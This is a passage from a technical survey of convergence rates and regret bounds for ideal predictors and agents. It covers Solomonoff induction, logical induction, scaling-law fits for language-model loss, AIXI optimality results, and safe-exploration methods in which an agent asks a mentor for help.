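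The objection is that the predictions depend on the choice of machine. In most programming languages, "print zeros forever" is shorter than "print ten zeros, then ones forever". But one can design a language in which the second is shorter, and a predictor based on it may expect a 1 after ten zeros. Defenders reply that the predictors for all such machines converge as data accumulate.

The reply is correct, but it gives no waiting time that holds for every machine. Suppose that on some machine the program "zeros for a trillion steps, then ones" takes 10 bits, while "zeros forever" takes 1,000. The odds then favour the first program by 2⁹⁹⁰ to 1. Both programs fit the first trillion zeros, so seeing those zeros doesn't change the odds. A predictor built on this machine disagrees with an ordinary predictor about the next step, and the data can correct it only after that step.

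Neth poses a dilemma for defenders of the ideal predictor. No scientist or machine can use the exact predictor, but its computable approximations are not guaranteed to converge, even eventually, so a defender who adopts them loses the reply to the charge of arbitrariness.

Hilary Putnam's diagonal argument shows how far a computable predictor can fall short. Given any such predictor, we can generate a sequence by running it at each step and printing whichever symbol it gives the lower probability. The predictor's error is then at least 1/2 at every step. Yet a short program generates the sequence, since it needs only the predictor's code and a few more lines. A second computable predictor with this program among its candidates would soon learn the sequence, so the two predictors' forecasts would never converge.

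This means that no computable predictor learns every computable sequence, but more modest guarantees are possible. If we give 1,000 programs equal weights and average their predictions, the earlier derivation still works with 1/1,000 in place of 2^(−k). The total error is at most log 1,000, or about 6.9, provided that one of the programs generates the sequence. The assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses a learner considers is called realizability. Solomonoff's predictor needs only a weak form of it, that some program generates the data, but this generality makes the predictor uncomputable. AIXI, which acts on such predictions, is uncomputable for the same reason.

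Another approach is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. It is a computable method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It treats the probabilities as market prices and revises them every day. Its defining condition is that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. This condition alone implies many good properties, including that the probability of every provable statement goes to 1.

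The condition applies only in the limit. A trader who makes a trillion dollars from bad prices and then stops has not made an unlimited profit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether a market meets the condition. Like the sequence whose first trillion terms are 5,000, a logical inductor could therefore have any prices for the first trillion days.

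There is also no computable convergence rate that works for each statement. The probabilities of provable statements go to 1 and those of refutable statements go to 0. With such a rate, a program could wait until a statement's probability was within 1/4 of its limit, then check whether it was above or below 1/2. This would separate all the provable statements from all the refutable ones, which logicians have shown no program can do for ordinary arithmetic.

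### Fitted rates for language models

Language model training uses the same measure of error as Solomonoff's bound. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict text. The loss is the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Developers usually use a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs, to describe how this loss falls.

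In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted the formula

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. Their estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered much of the data from one of the original figures and fitted the same formula again. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37.

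For a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, like DeepMind's Chinchilla, the two fits predict nearly the same loss, 1.94 and 1.97. But in the first fit the loss can still fall by about 0.25 before it reaches the floor, and in the second by only about 0.16.

They also imply slow progress compared with the ideal predictor. Solomonoff's cap on the average error after n symbols is 0.693k/n, so ten times as much data makes the cap ten times smaller. In the two fits, the same increase shrinks the data term by a factor of only 1.9 or 2.3. This comparison overstates the ideal predictor's advantage, because the cap provides no useful limit until n is larger than k, and nobody knows k for human text, the length of the shortest program behind it.

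A scaling law summarizes past runs of one training method. It is not an error bound, because no theorem guarantees that the next model will fall on the curve. The constants can also change when researchers improve the method.

The best public record of how a leading developer's loss has changed is in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in November 2026. It reports log-perplexity, another name for the loss, on a fixed sample of the company's own code that the models did not train on. The loss is about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major mathematical results in 2026. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%.

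In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record of 13 models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted two connected straight lines to the record, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

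Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. Extrapolating from the data up to 2025 would have given badly wrong timing, even though the trend had held for over three years. The later rate can't continue for long, since it would bring the loss to zero in about five years. A loss of zero would mean predicting every token of the code with certainty, which Pachocki does not think possible, and he says that nobody knows how low the loss can go.

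Scaling laws describe what happens when one method gets more weights and data. The acceleration doesn't refute them, because a record over time also includes changes of method. OpenAI attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and to a smaller extent to automation.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator thezvi mentions a concern that the record may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would make the improvement before 2026 look too small. It would not explain a bend in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again. Thezvi also reports that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact and that OpenAI admits the sample is small, but he doubts that this explains the pattern. Microsoft has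 since tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same sample with the same tokenizer and obtained 0.819, which gives at least one directly comparable outside figure.

Anthropic followed with its own curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant. As thezvi observes, OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the models became much more capable through reasoning and other training after pretraining. So even a reliable rate for the loss would not give a rate for what the models can do.

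## The ideal agent in arbitrary environments: why no general regret bound exists

No agent has a useful bound on its regret across all computable environments, because its actions affect what happens next and some of its mistakes are irreversible. The total error of Solomonoff's predictor does have an upper bound, because a wrong prediction doesn't affect the symbols that follow.

### The formula for AIXI

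Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define AIXI as the best policy for a weighted mixture of all computable environments. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history. At each step, AIXI acts on the policy π that maximizes

Σ_ν w(ν | h) · V(π, ν, h).

The history h contains all the actions, observations and rewards so far. The sum runs over every computable environment ν, meaning every program that takes in the agent's actions and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. The weight w(ν | h) is the probability AIXI gives to ν being the true environment. It starts at 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν. After each step, AIXI multiplies the weight by the probability ν gave to the observation and reward that occurred, then rescales all the weights so they add up to 1.

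The last term, V(π, ν, h), is the value of the policy in ν from now on:

V = (1 − γ) × the expected value of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …).

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the coming rewards, each between 0 and 1. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The factor 1 − γ keeps V between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, the rewards more than 459 steps ahead together carry less than 1% of the weight.

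AIXI explores only when doing so maximises its expected discounted reward, and it has no separate rule for exploration. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.5, and a second lever gives either 1 every time or 0 every time. At γ = 0.99, AIXI tries the second lever if it assigns a probability above about 1% to the lever giving 1, because a failed test loses the reward from only one pull. If a failed test also permanently jams the first lever, the probability has to exceed 50%. Below these thresholds, AIXI never pulls the second lever, so it never learns what reward that lever gives.

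### Two doors

In each of two environments, an agent first chooses between a left door and a right door, and this choice determines its reward at every later step. In the first environment, the left door gives a reward of 1 per step and the right door gives 0. In the second, the rewards are swapped. The door with reward 0 leads to a trap, a situation with low reward that no later action can escape.

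Before its first action, the agent can't tell which environment it is in, so it must choose left with the same probability q in both. After T steps, its expected regret is (1 − q)T in the first environment and qT in the second. These add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. An agent that tosses a coin has an expected regret of half a million after a million steps in either environment, and an agent that favours one door does worse in one of them. The argument holds regardless of the agent's computing power, so it covers AIXI. It also holds for every T, so it doesn't depend on a rate of convergence.

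Letting the agent explore first doesn't help, because for any number of steps k, there are two computable environments that look identical for k steps and then present the two doors. In at least one of them, the agent's regret is at least (T − k)/2. A general regret bound therefore has to exclude some environments or assume that the agent gets some help.

Caution can also increase regret. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports experiments with levers, one of which could be a trap, comparing ordinary Bayesian agents with an infra-Bayesian agent. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to whether the world is risky and prepares for the worse case. It matched or beat the others in risky worlds but had substantially higher regret when the world was relatively safe.

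### The dogmatic prior

AIXI does have the highest expected reward if we weight the environments by its own prior. Leike and Hutter show how little this guarantees.

For any computable policy π, however poor, we can define an environment that behaves like AIXI's usual mixture while the agent follows π but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. Leike and Hutter construct a prior that weights this environment against the usual mixture by 1 to ε. With ε = 0.01, AIXI gives a 99% probability to any deviation being ruinous, so it values deviating at no more than 0.01 and follows π for as long as it expects more than that from π. The evidence can't correct the prior, because this environment and the usual mixture make the same predictions while the agent follows π. In a task that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, such a prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only every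 third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random.

The prior depends on the choice of machine that runs the programs, as it does for Solomonoff's predictor. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run programs written for the usual one. Those 7 bits raise the cap on the predictor's total error by about 5, but the same change of machine can leave AIXI earning 0.02 per step where 1 was available.

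Two other optimality claims for AIXI have similar problems. The Legg–Hutter score, which Shane Legg and Hutter proposed as a measure of intelligence, is an agent's average value over all computable environments, weighted by the prior. AIXI has the maximum score by definition, provided the agent and the score use the same machine. If the score uses a different machine, a policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. For any version of AIXI, there is also a machine that puts nearly all the weight on a two-door environment in which AIXI's first action leads to the trap.

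The second claim is that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every policy has this property. Wherever a rival first acts differently from a given policy, some computable environment gives a reward of 1 forever after the policy's action and 0 forever after any other, so the rival does worse in that environment.

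These priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the machines behind them unnatural. The priors don't show that AIXI would behave badly with an ordinary programming language. But Markus Müller tried to single out the natural machines mathematically and failed, and without such a criterion, AIXI's optimality depends on a choice of machine that the theory doesn't settle. AIXI does have a weaker guarantee for every machine. Its estimate of the reward its own policy will get converges to the true value, but it may never learn the value of actions it doesn't take.

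### Asymptotic optimality

An agent's optimality gap is the difference between its expected future reward and the best achievable from its present situation. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap goes to zero in every environment of the class, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over time does. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI has neither property for the class of all computable environments, because it eventually stops exploring.

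| Agent | What goes to zero | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| BayesExp (2013) | The gap averaged over time | The horizon grows more slowly than time |
| Thompson sampling (2016) | The expected gap at step t | The true environment is in a countable class |
| Inq (2019) | The gap itself, with probability 1 | The horizon stays bounded |
| AIQI (2026) | Any excess of the gap over a chosen ε, with probability 1 | The agent's predictors include the correct one |

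None of these results comes with a rate.

Lattimore and Hutter also proved that no deterministic agent can achieve the strong version. If "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" always gives 0, an agent whose gap goes to zero must eventually stop playing long runs of "down". Another environment looks the same to this agent, but there a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for as long as the run continues. The agent never finds this reward, so it stays at least 0.25 below the best achievable. Random exploration avoids the problem because an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores less and less but never stops.

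In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, acts optimally for that environment over one horizon, and draws again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) prove in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that the expected gap goes to zero. The true environment never loses all its weight, so the agent keeps drawing it, and tests rule out environments in which the agent expected too much reward. In a single run, though, the gap can reopen infinitely often, because the agent never entirely stops testing.

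One of their examples shows how long the wait can be. A first lever gives a reward of 1 − ε, one of n other levers gives 1, and the rest give 0. Thompson sampling tries about n/2 levers before it finds the best one. A Bayes-optimal agent, which, like AIXI, maximizes expected discounted reward, stays with the first lever and loses ε at every step forever, so it is not asymptotically optimal. With a million levers and ε = 0.001, Thompson sampling loses about 500,000 in reward during its search, while the Bayes-optimal agent takes 500 million steps to lose as much.

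Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, achieve the strong version with Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq considers experiments of every length and is more likely to carry out those it expects to yield more information. The total information available is finite, so the exploration dies out. However, Inq decides afresh at every step, and its chance of taking any given step of an m-step experiment is at most 1/(m²(m + 1)), which is 1 in 1,100 for a ten-step experiment. Completing a ten-step experiment would therefore take more than 10³⁰ attempts on average, unless Inq happens to choose the same actions for other reasons.

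AIQI, which Kim and Lee (2026) introduced in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, predicts the total reward that would follow each action without modelling the environment. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except that it acts at random with a small fixed probability. With probability 1, its gap eventually stays within any ε chosen in advance. This guarantee requires a "grain of truth", meaning that the predictors AIQI considers must include the correct one. The condition is demanding because the correct predictions depend on the agent's own future behaviour.

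Kim and Lee give explicit settings for AIQI. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, at most one action in 10,000 may be random, and the agent must predict its rewards over 917 steps. But they give no bound on how long the agent takes to learn. With two actions, their proof requires the predicted probabilities to come within about 10^(−1,682) of the true ones, and the theorem that guarantees this will happen gives no rate. A sharper proof might need far less accuracy, but this one doesn't help estimate the training time.

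### Optimal inside a trap

An agent that opens the wrong door in the two-door environment is asymptotically optimal from the next step onward. The best achievable reward inside the trap is 0 and the agent gets 0, so its gap is 0. But its regret grows by 1 at every step. Lattimore and Hutter pointed out this consequence of their definition and considered it unavoidable for learning in environments with traps.

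The requirement can lead agents into traps. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) assumes that no course of action brings nearly maximal reward forever. It proves that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must then try everything infinitely often, because any course of action might start to yield a large reward. If one of the things to try carries a 1% risk of destruction each time, the chance of surviving 459 tries is below 1%, and the chance of surviving forever is zero. The agent can avoid destruction only if opportunities to risk it stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, since a real-world agent with no means of destroying itself can do very little.

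Their theorem is also a limit argument, and it doesn't bound when the fatal exploratory action will happen. Exploration becomes rarer over time, so that action might come after a trillion steps. The theorem also covers only agents that are certain to learn every computable environment, which no practical system is. It is better evidence against asymptotic optimality as a design goal than for a prediction about real machines.

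### Environments that allow recovery

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues obtain a regret result by assuming the environment is recoverable, which excludes traps. Suppose an agent in such an environment behaves as badly as possible for t steps and then switches to the best policy. The difference between its expected future value and what it would have been had the agent followed that policy all along must go to zero as t grows.

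Recoverability depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the worst mistakes take 1,000 steps to repair. With γ fixed at 0.99, an agent gives almost no weight to rewards that far away, so the loss looks nearly total no matter how late the mistake comes. If the horizon grows with time, 1,000 steps eventually become a small part of it, so the environment is recoverable.

In a recoverable environment, an agent whose expected gap goes to zero has sublinear regret, given mild conditions on the discounting. The proof contains an inequality that shows what is missing. Let t₀ be the step from which the agent's expected future value stays within ε of what any other policy would have by then. After m steps, the regret is at most

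t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + H · (1 + ε)/(1 − ε),

where H is the horizon, the number of steps that carry all but a share ε of the weight. One discount rule that Leike and colleagues suggest gives a horizon of about 9,200 steps after a million steps, for ε = 0.01. If t₀ is 1,000, the regret over that million steps is at most about 20,000, or 0.02 per step. If t₀ is a million, the bound is more than a million, which is vacuous because the agent can't lose more than 1 per step. The theorem guarantees that t₀ exists and sets no limit on its size.

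Conversely, low regret does not imply asymptotic optimality. An agent that pulls a wrong lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes 20 mistakes in a million steps. Its regret is tiny, but it is not asymptotically optimal, because its value falls below the optimal value again at every mistake.

### An endpoint at an unknown distance

In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) compares eight notions of optimality and concludes that only asymptotic optimality is objective, nontrivial and achievable in general environments. He and his colleagues would prefer finite guarantees, but they think these are likely impossible without further assumptions.

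No single waiting time is long enough for an agent to become nearly optimal in every computable environment. Suppose the right lever always pays 0.5, and the left lever pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. If the left lever never starts to pay, an agent that is nearly optimal from step one trillion must hardly ever pull it after that. If the left lever starts to pay at step one trillion, the same agent will probably miss the change for a while, so it is not nearly optimal in that environment.

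In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose contributors include Hutter and Legg, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue that AIXI is a useful endpoint for a continuum of machine intelligence that runs from human-level systems through superintelligence. They argue that forecasts extrapolated from current systems may miss ways in which superintelligence is different, while the theory of AIXI gives an upper bound on it. They state that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under AIXI's prior, but that AIXI doesn't get the most reward in every environment.

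This use of AIXI as a ceiling is sound and needs no convergence rate, because the inequality holds for every agent, whatever its size. But Leike and Hutter's results show that the ceiling depends on the choice of machine, which Genewein and colleagues acknowledge may matter in practice. A claim that capable systems will behave like AIXI would also need a separate argument, because a ceiling on an agent's score doesn't imply it.

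Genewein and colleagues say that a "significant gap" remains between AIXI theory and current practice, but their overview of the theory does not quantify it. Some algorithms approximate AIXI from below and are guaranteed to improve with more computation. The brute-force versions need very rapidly growing computation for linear gains, and the more sophisticated ones are still being researched. Leike proves that a program can approximate AIXI to within any ε in the sense that its answers eventually settle, but, as with Specker's sequence, there may be no way to tell when they have.

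Some simple approximations of AIXI are too large to build. Leike and Hutter note that, for large enough k, a table of AIXI's actions for the first k steps scores almost as well as AIXI, because discounting makes later rewards negligible. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, only two possible observations per step and a tolerance of 1%, the table would need about 10¹³⁸ entries.

Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective compute, which combines better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Using that estimate to forecast how closely real systems will approach AIXI would require knowing how the distance shrinks with computation. Genewein and colleagues treat the relation between compute and capability as an open question, and scaling laws for current models don't measure distance from AIXI.

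## Regret bounds obtained by restricting the environment or allowing help

Excluding some environments or giving the agent help makes regret bounds possible, but these approaches require either a waiting time or a number of questions.

### A finite list of environments

Suppose the true environment is one of m known deterministic candidates. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) describes an agent that picks the candidate with the highest achievable reward and follows the best policy for it. When an observation contradicts that candidate, the agent discards every candidate that doesn't fit what it has observed and picks again.

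Until a contradiction comes, the agent gets the reward it expected, which is at least the best achievable in the true environment, because the true environment is still on the list. It can therefore fall well short only in the steps just before a contradiction, and each contradiction removes at least one candidate. If values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the optimality gap exceeds ε on at most

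m · log(1/ε)/(1 − γ)

steps. With 1,000 candidates, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, that is about 460,000 steps.

This bound limits errors but not regret. Like asymptotic optimality, it doesn't count the reward an agent keeps losing inside a trap.

Learning is much slower in stochastic environments, because an unlikely observation doesn't refute a candidate. Sunehag and Hutter give no rate for their agent in this case. *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) gives one for a different algorithm. Its agent looks for the policy on which two remaining candidates' predictions differ most. If they differ by enough, the agent follows that policy for a while and compares the reward it gets with what each candidate predicted. It drops a candidate whose total prediction error is too large. If all the candidates' predictions are similar, it acts on the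 first candidate.

With N candidates, the number of steps with a gap above ε is, up to logarithms, of order N/(ε²(1 − γ)). For the same 1,000 candidates, γ and ε, that expression is a billion. Lattimore and colleagues give constants, one of which is 2¹⁶, that bring the guarantee to nearly 10¹⁹ steps for a 5% chance of failure. Some of the excess probably comes from the proof, but the dependence on N does not, because they also describe a class of N environments in which no algorithm can do better than this order. Each environment has N actions, one of which is slightly better than the rest.

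A predictor that averages N programs has a total error of at most log N. It observes the next symbol whatever it predicted, but an agent that pulls one lever may learn nothing about the others. If the candidates are all the environments with a 100-bit program, N can be as large as 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰.

For an infinite class, N becomes the number of groups needed to cover the class, where any given policy has nearly the same value in every environment in a group. No finite number of groups covers the class of all computable environments, and Lattimore and colleagues confirm that no finite bound holds for that class.

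### Markov decision processes

In a Markov decision process, the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. An agent can therefore use what it learns in one state to rule out many environments at once, instead of testing them one by one.

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the UCRL2 algorithm for processes with S states and A actions per state. Their third parameter, the diameter D, is the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that average is largest. If D is finite, the process has no traps.

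UCRL2 estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from experience and puts a margin of error around each estimate. Among all the processes within these margins, it picks the one with the highest achievable average reward and follows the best policy for it. It recomputes the policy once it has used some action in some state as often in the current round as in all earlier rounds together. The agent either does well because the optimistic choice was right, or collects data about the actions it overrated, which shrinks their margins of error.

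After n tries of an action, the margin is about 1/√n, and these margins add up to about 2√n over the n tries. This is where the square root of time in the bound comes from. The diameter enters because a mistaken move can take the agent to a bad region from which it needs up to D steps to return. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after T steps is at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ)).

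For a small environment with 20 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 10, the bound with δ = 0.05 is vacuous for the first 4.7 billion steps. It guarantees an average loss of at most 0.1 per step after about 560 billion steps, which would take almost 18 years at a thousand decisions a second. A simpler formula that Jaksch and colleagues derive from the bound gives 1.15 trillion steps.

The number of steps grows slightly faster than the square of the number of states. With 2,000 states and the same diameter, it is about 7 × 10¹⁵. If yes-or-no features describe the state, each additional feature doubles the number of states and roughly quadruples the number of steps.

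Jaksch and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there is a process on which its expected regret is at least 0.015 · √(DSAT), provided there are at least 10 states, at least 10 actions, a large enough diameter and T ≥ DSA. Growth with the square root of T is therefore unavoidable in the worst case. But when T ≥ DSA, this lower bound is at most 0.015 per step, so it can't be used to show that reaching an average loss below 0.1 takes long, let alone 560 billion steps.

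They also prove a bound that grows only with log T, but it is not uniform across environments because it depends on the gap g between the average rewards of the best and second-best policies. In the example, at T = 10¹⁵, its main term is about 40 times smaller than the first bound if g is 0.1, and about 25 times larger if g is 0.0001.

### Better rates and better measures

For years the upper and lower bounds differed by a factor that grew with the diameter D and the number of states S. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) closed the gap up to logarithmic factors with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. Its bound replaces the diameter with the bias span c, the largest difference in long-run total reward between two starting states. The bias span is never larger than the diameter and can be far smaller, because a distant state that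 doesn't matter for reward increases the diameter but not the span.

The leading term of the regret bound is of order √(cSAT), which is optimal. The other term grows only as T^(9/20), but has a factor of c · S^(5/2) · A^(3/2) and a squared logarithm. With c = 10, 20 states, 4 actions and every unspecified constant set to 1, this second term is larger until T is around 10¹⁵⁰. Guaranteeing an average loss of 0.1 would then take about 2 × 10¹⁷ steps, far more than UCRL2's bound requires. The result shows what rate is possible in the limit, but UCRL2's older bound is more useful for a problem of this size.

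Other work stops treating the number of states as the basic measure of difficulty. In 2021 Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced the decision-estimation coefficient, which Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, explain and extend. Suppose the agent has a current estimate of how its actions lead to outcomes, and a class of models that might be true. It chooses probabilities p for its actions. The coefficient is

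min over p of max over M of (best average reward in M − average reward of p in M),

where M ranges over the models that p would barely distinguish from the estimate. More exactly, the squared Hellinger distance between their predicted outcomes, averaged over p, must be at most ε². The Hellinger distance is a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

Each action should either earn high reward or give the agent information. If a model differs visibly from the estimate under p, the agent will soon find out which is right. Only models that look the same as the estimate under p could lower the agent's reward for a long time.

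In the estimated model, each of four levers pays 1 half the time. In each alternative model, one lever pays slightly more often. If ε is 0.01 and the agent pulls the levers equally often, a model in which one lever pays 52.8% of the time is just within the limit. The agent misses that lever three times out of four, so it loses about 0.021 per step on average, which is the coefficient. For k levers, the coefficient grows roughly as √k. If a fifth action reveals the best lever, taking it on slightly more than 0.02% of steps is enough to distinguish all the alternatives from the estimate, so the problem becomes far easier despite the extra action.

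The regret is then roughly T times the coefficient, with ε² set to the total estimation error divided by T. For a finite class, that total error is about the logarithm of the number of models. Foster and colleagues proved nearly matching upper and lower bounds of this type for any class of models, but using them requires calculating the coefficient for each class. Appel and Kosoy bound a version of the coefficient for environments whose states have nothing in common, and their bound again depends on the number of states.

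### An advisor who avoids traps

All the bounds so far either assume an environment without traps or don't count the loss from falling into one. An agent can do better if it has a mentor to ask, and in the two-door example it needs to ask only one question.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies an agent that can hand any decision to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and in every state must take a best action with at least some small probability p. An advisor can meet both conditions and still perform badly. For example, if the task is to choose among levers and none is dangerous, an advisor who pulls levers at random meets both.

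The agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. It draws one at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis over a fixed number of steps. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor a nonzero probability of taking that action. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters traps. If not, the agent delegates to the advisor. The advisor's choice is informative because at least one hypothesis gives the agent's intended action a probability of zero, while the hypothesis the agent is following gives that action a probability greater than p. The agent also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

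Kosoy measures time by the horizon, 1/(1 − γ). The regret per step shrinks as the horizon to the power −1/4, and the number of delegations grows as the horizon's fourth root. The constants depend heavily on the number of hypotheses, N. Suppose there are 10 hypotheses and 4 actions, p is 0.1, a recoverable mistake loses about 9 units of reward, and the one unspecified constant is 1. Guaranteeing an average loss of at most 0.1 then requires a horizon of about 3 trillion steps. With probability at least 80%, the agent would delegate fewer than about 6 million times, or about twice per million steps. With 100 hypotheses, the required horizon is two million times longer.

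The agent therefore rarely needs the advisor and ends up close to optimal, even if the advisor is mediocre. But the analysis covers only a finite number of states and hypotheses, and the true pair of environment and advisor must be one of those hypotheses.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A robot or a medical system will almost never meet exactly the same situation twice, so *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes each situation as a point in n-dimensional space. At each step the agent chooses an action or asks a mentor. The agent never observes an action's probability of avoiding catastrophe. The regret is the mentor's probability of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe, minus the agent's.

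Their main assumption is local generalization. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a situation at distance r from the current one, its risk in the current step differs from the mentor's by at most L · r, for some constant L.

This alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks on a vanishing share of steps, its worst-case regret still goes to 1. Suppose L is 1 and the situations are spread evenly over a line of length 1, divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions carries no risk. The other action's risk rises from zero at the edges of the section to 1/20,000 in the middle. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and about half of those guesses are wrong. It therefore takes around 450,000 risks averaging 1/40,000 each, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about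 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is never at risk.

The remedy is to limit how complicated the mentor's policy can be. Plaut and colleagues assume that the policy belongs to a known class with finite VC dimension d, and that the situations aren't too concentrated in any small region. Their agent keeps a weighted vote among the policies in the class. It occasionally asks the mentor for help at random to update the weights, and otherwise follows the vote, which keeps mistakes rare. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every recorded one in which the mentor took the proposed action, which limits the harm from each mistake.

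The total regret then falls as T^(−1/(2n+1)), up to constants and a logarithmic factor, while the number of questions grows more slowly than T. The agent has to know T in advance to set its threshold. With all other factors set to 1, the extra risk over a million steps in one dimension is about 0.01, and the agent asks about 100,000 questions. In ten dimensions, the same guarantee would require 10⁴² steps.

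*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn reward in a Markov decision process with traps and infinitely many states. It treats an action as a possible catastrophe if it leads to a state the mentor's action would not have led to. One such departure can reduce reward by at most 1 at every later step, so the regret over T steps is at most T + 1 times the total extra risk. If that risk is 0.001 over a million steps, the agent loses at most about 1,000 in reward compared with the mentor.

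The regret and the number of questions are then both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring a logarithmic factor in the regret. The table gives the number of steps needed for both the average loss and the share of steps with a question to fall to 0.1, with the logarithm and all other factors set to 1.

| Dimensions n | Regret and questions grow as | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 10⁴ |
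| 2 | T^(5/6) | 10⁶ |
| 5 | T^(11/12) | 10¹² |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 10²² |
| 100 | T^(201/202) | 10²⁰² |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large. The waiting time comes from having to cover an n-dimensional space with examples, and they expect that an initial set of recorded data would reduce it considerably. As they point out, the traps do not cause the slow rate, because Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for environments in which every error is recoverable.

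The guarantee compares their agent with the mentor, not with the best policy, so it is weak if the mentor is poor. Kosoy's agent can outperform its advisor, but it needs a complete list of hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues need no such list, but their agent must measure distances between situations perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has one.

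### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Kosoy's bound and the bounds for finite lists assume realizability. This assumption is implausible for an agent in the physical world, because the world is far more complicated than anything the agent can compute.

Infra-Bayesian methods weaken the assumption. In Appel and Kosoy's framework, a hypothesis assigns each action a set of probability distributions over outcomes instead of a single distribution. In one of their examples, a household robot can predict fairly well how objects move, but the people around it may react to its earlier behaviour in ways that no fixed distribution captures. A hypothesis counts as true if every outcome is drawn from a distribution in its set for the action taken, even if an adversary picks the distribution at each step, and several hypotheses can be true at once.

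Regret is also measured against a different standard, the guaranteed value of each true hypothesis. This is the highest average reward that some action can earn under the worst distribution the hypothesis allows for it. The agent has low regret if it earns nearly the guaranteed value of every true hypothesis. If the strongest true hypothesis guarantees an average reward of 0.7 from a lever whose actual average is 0.8, an agent that averages 0.7 has no regret.

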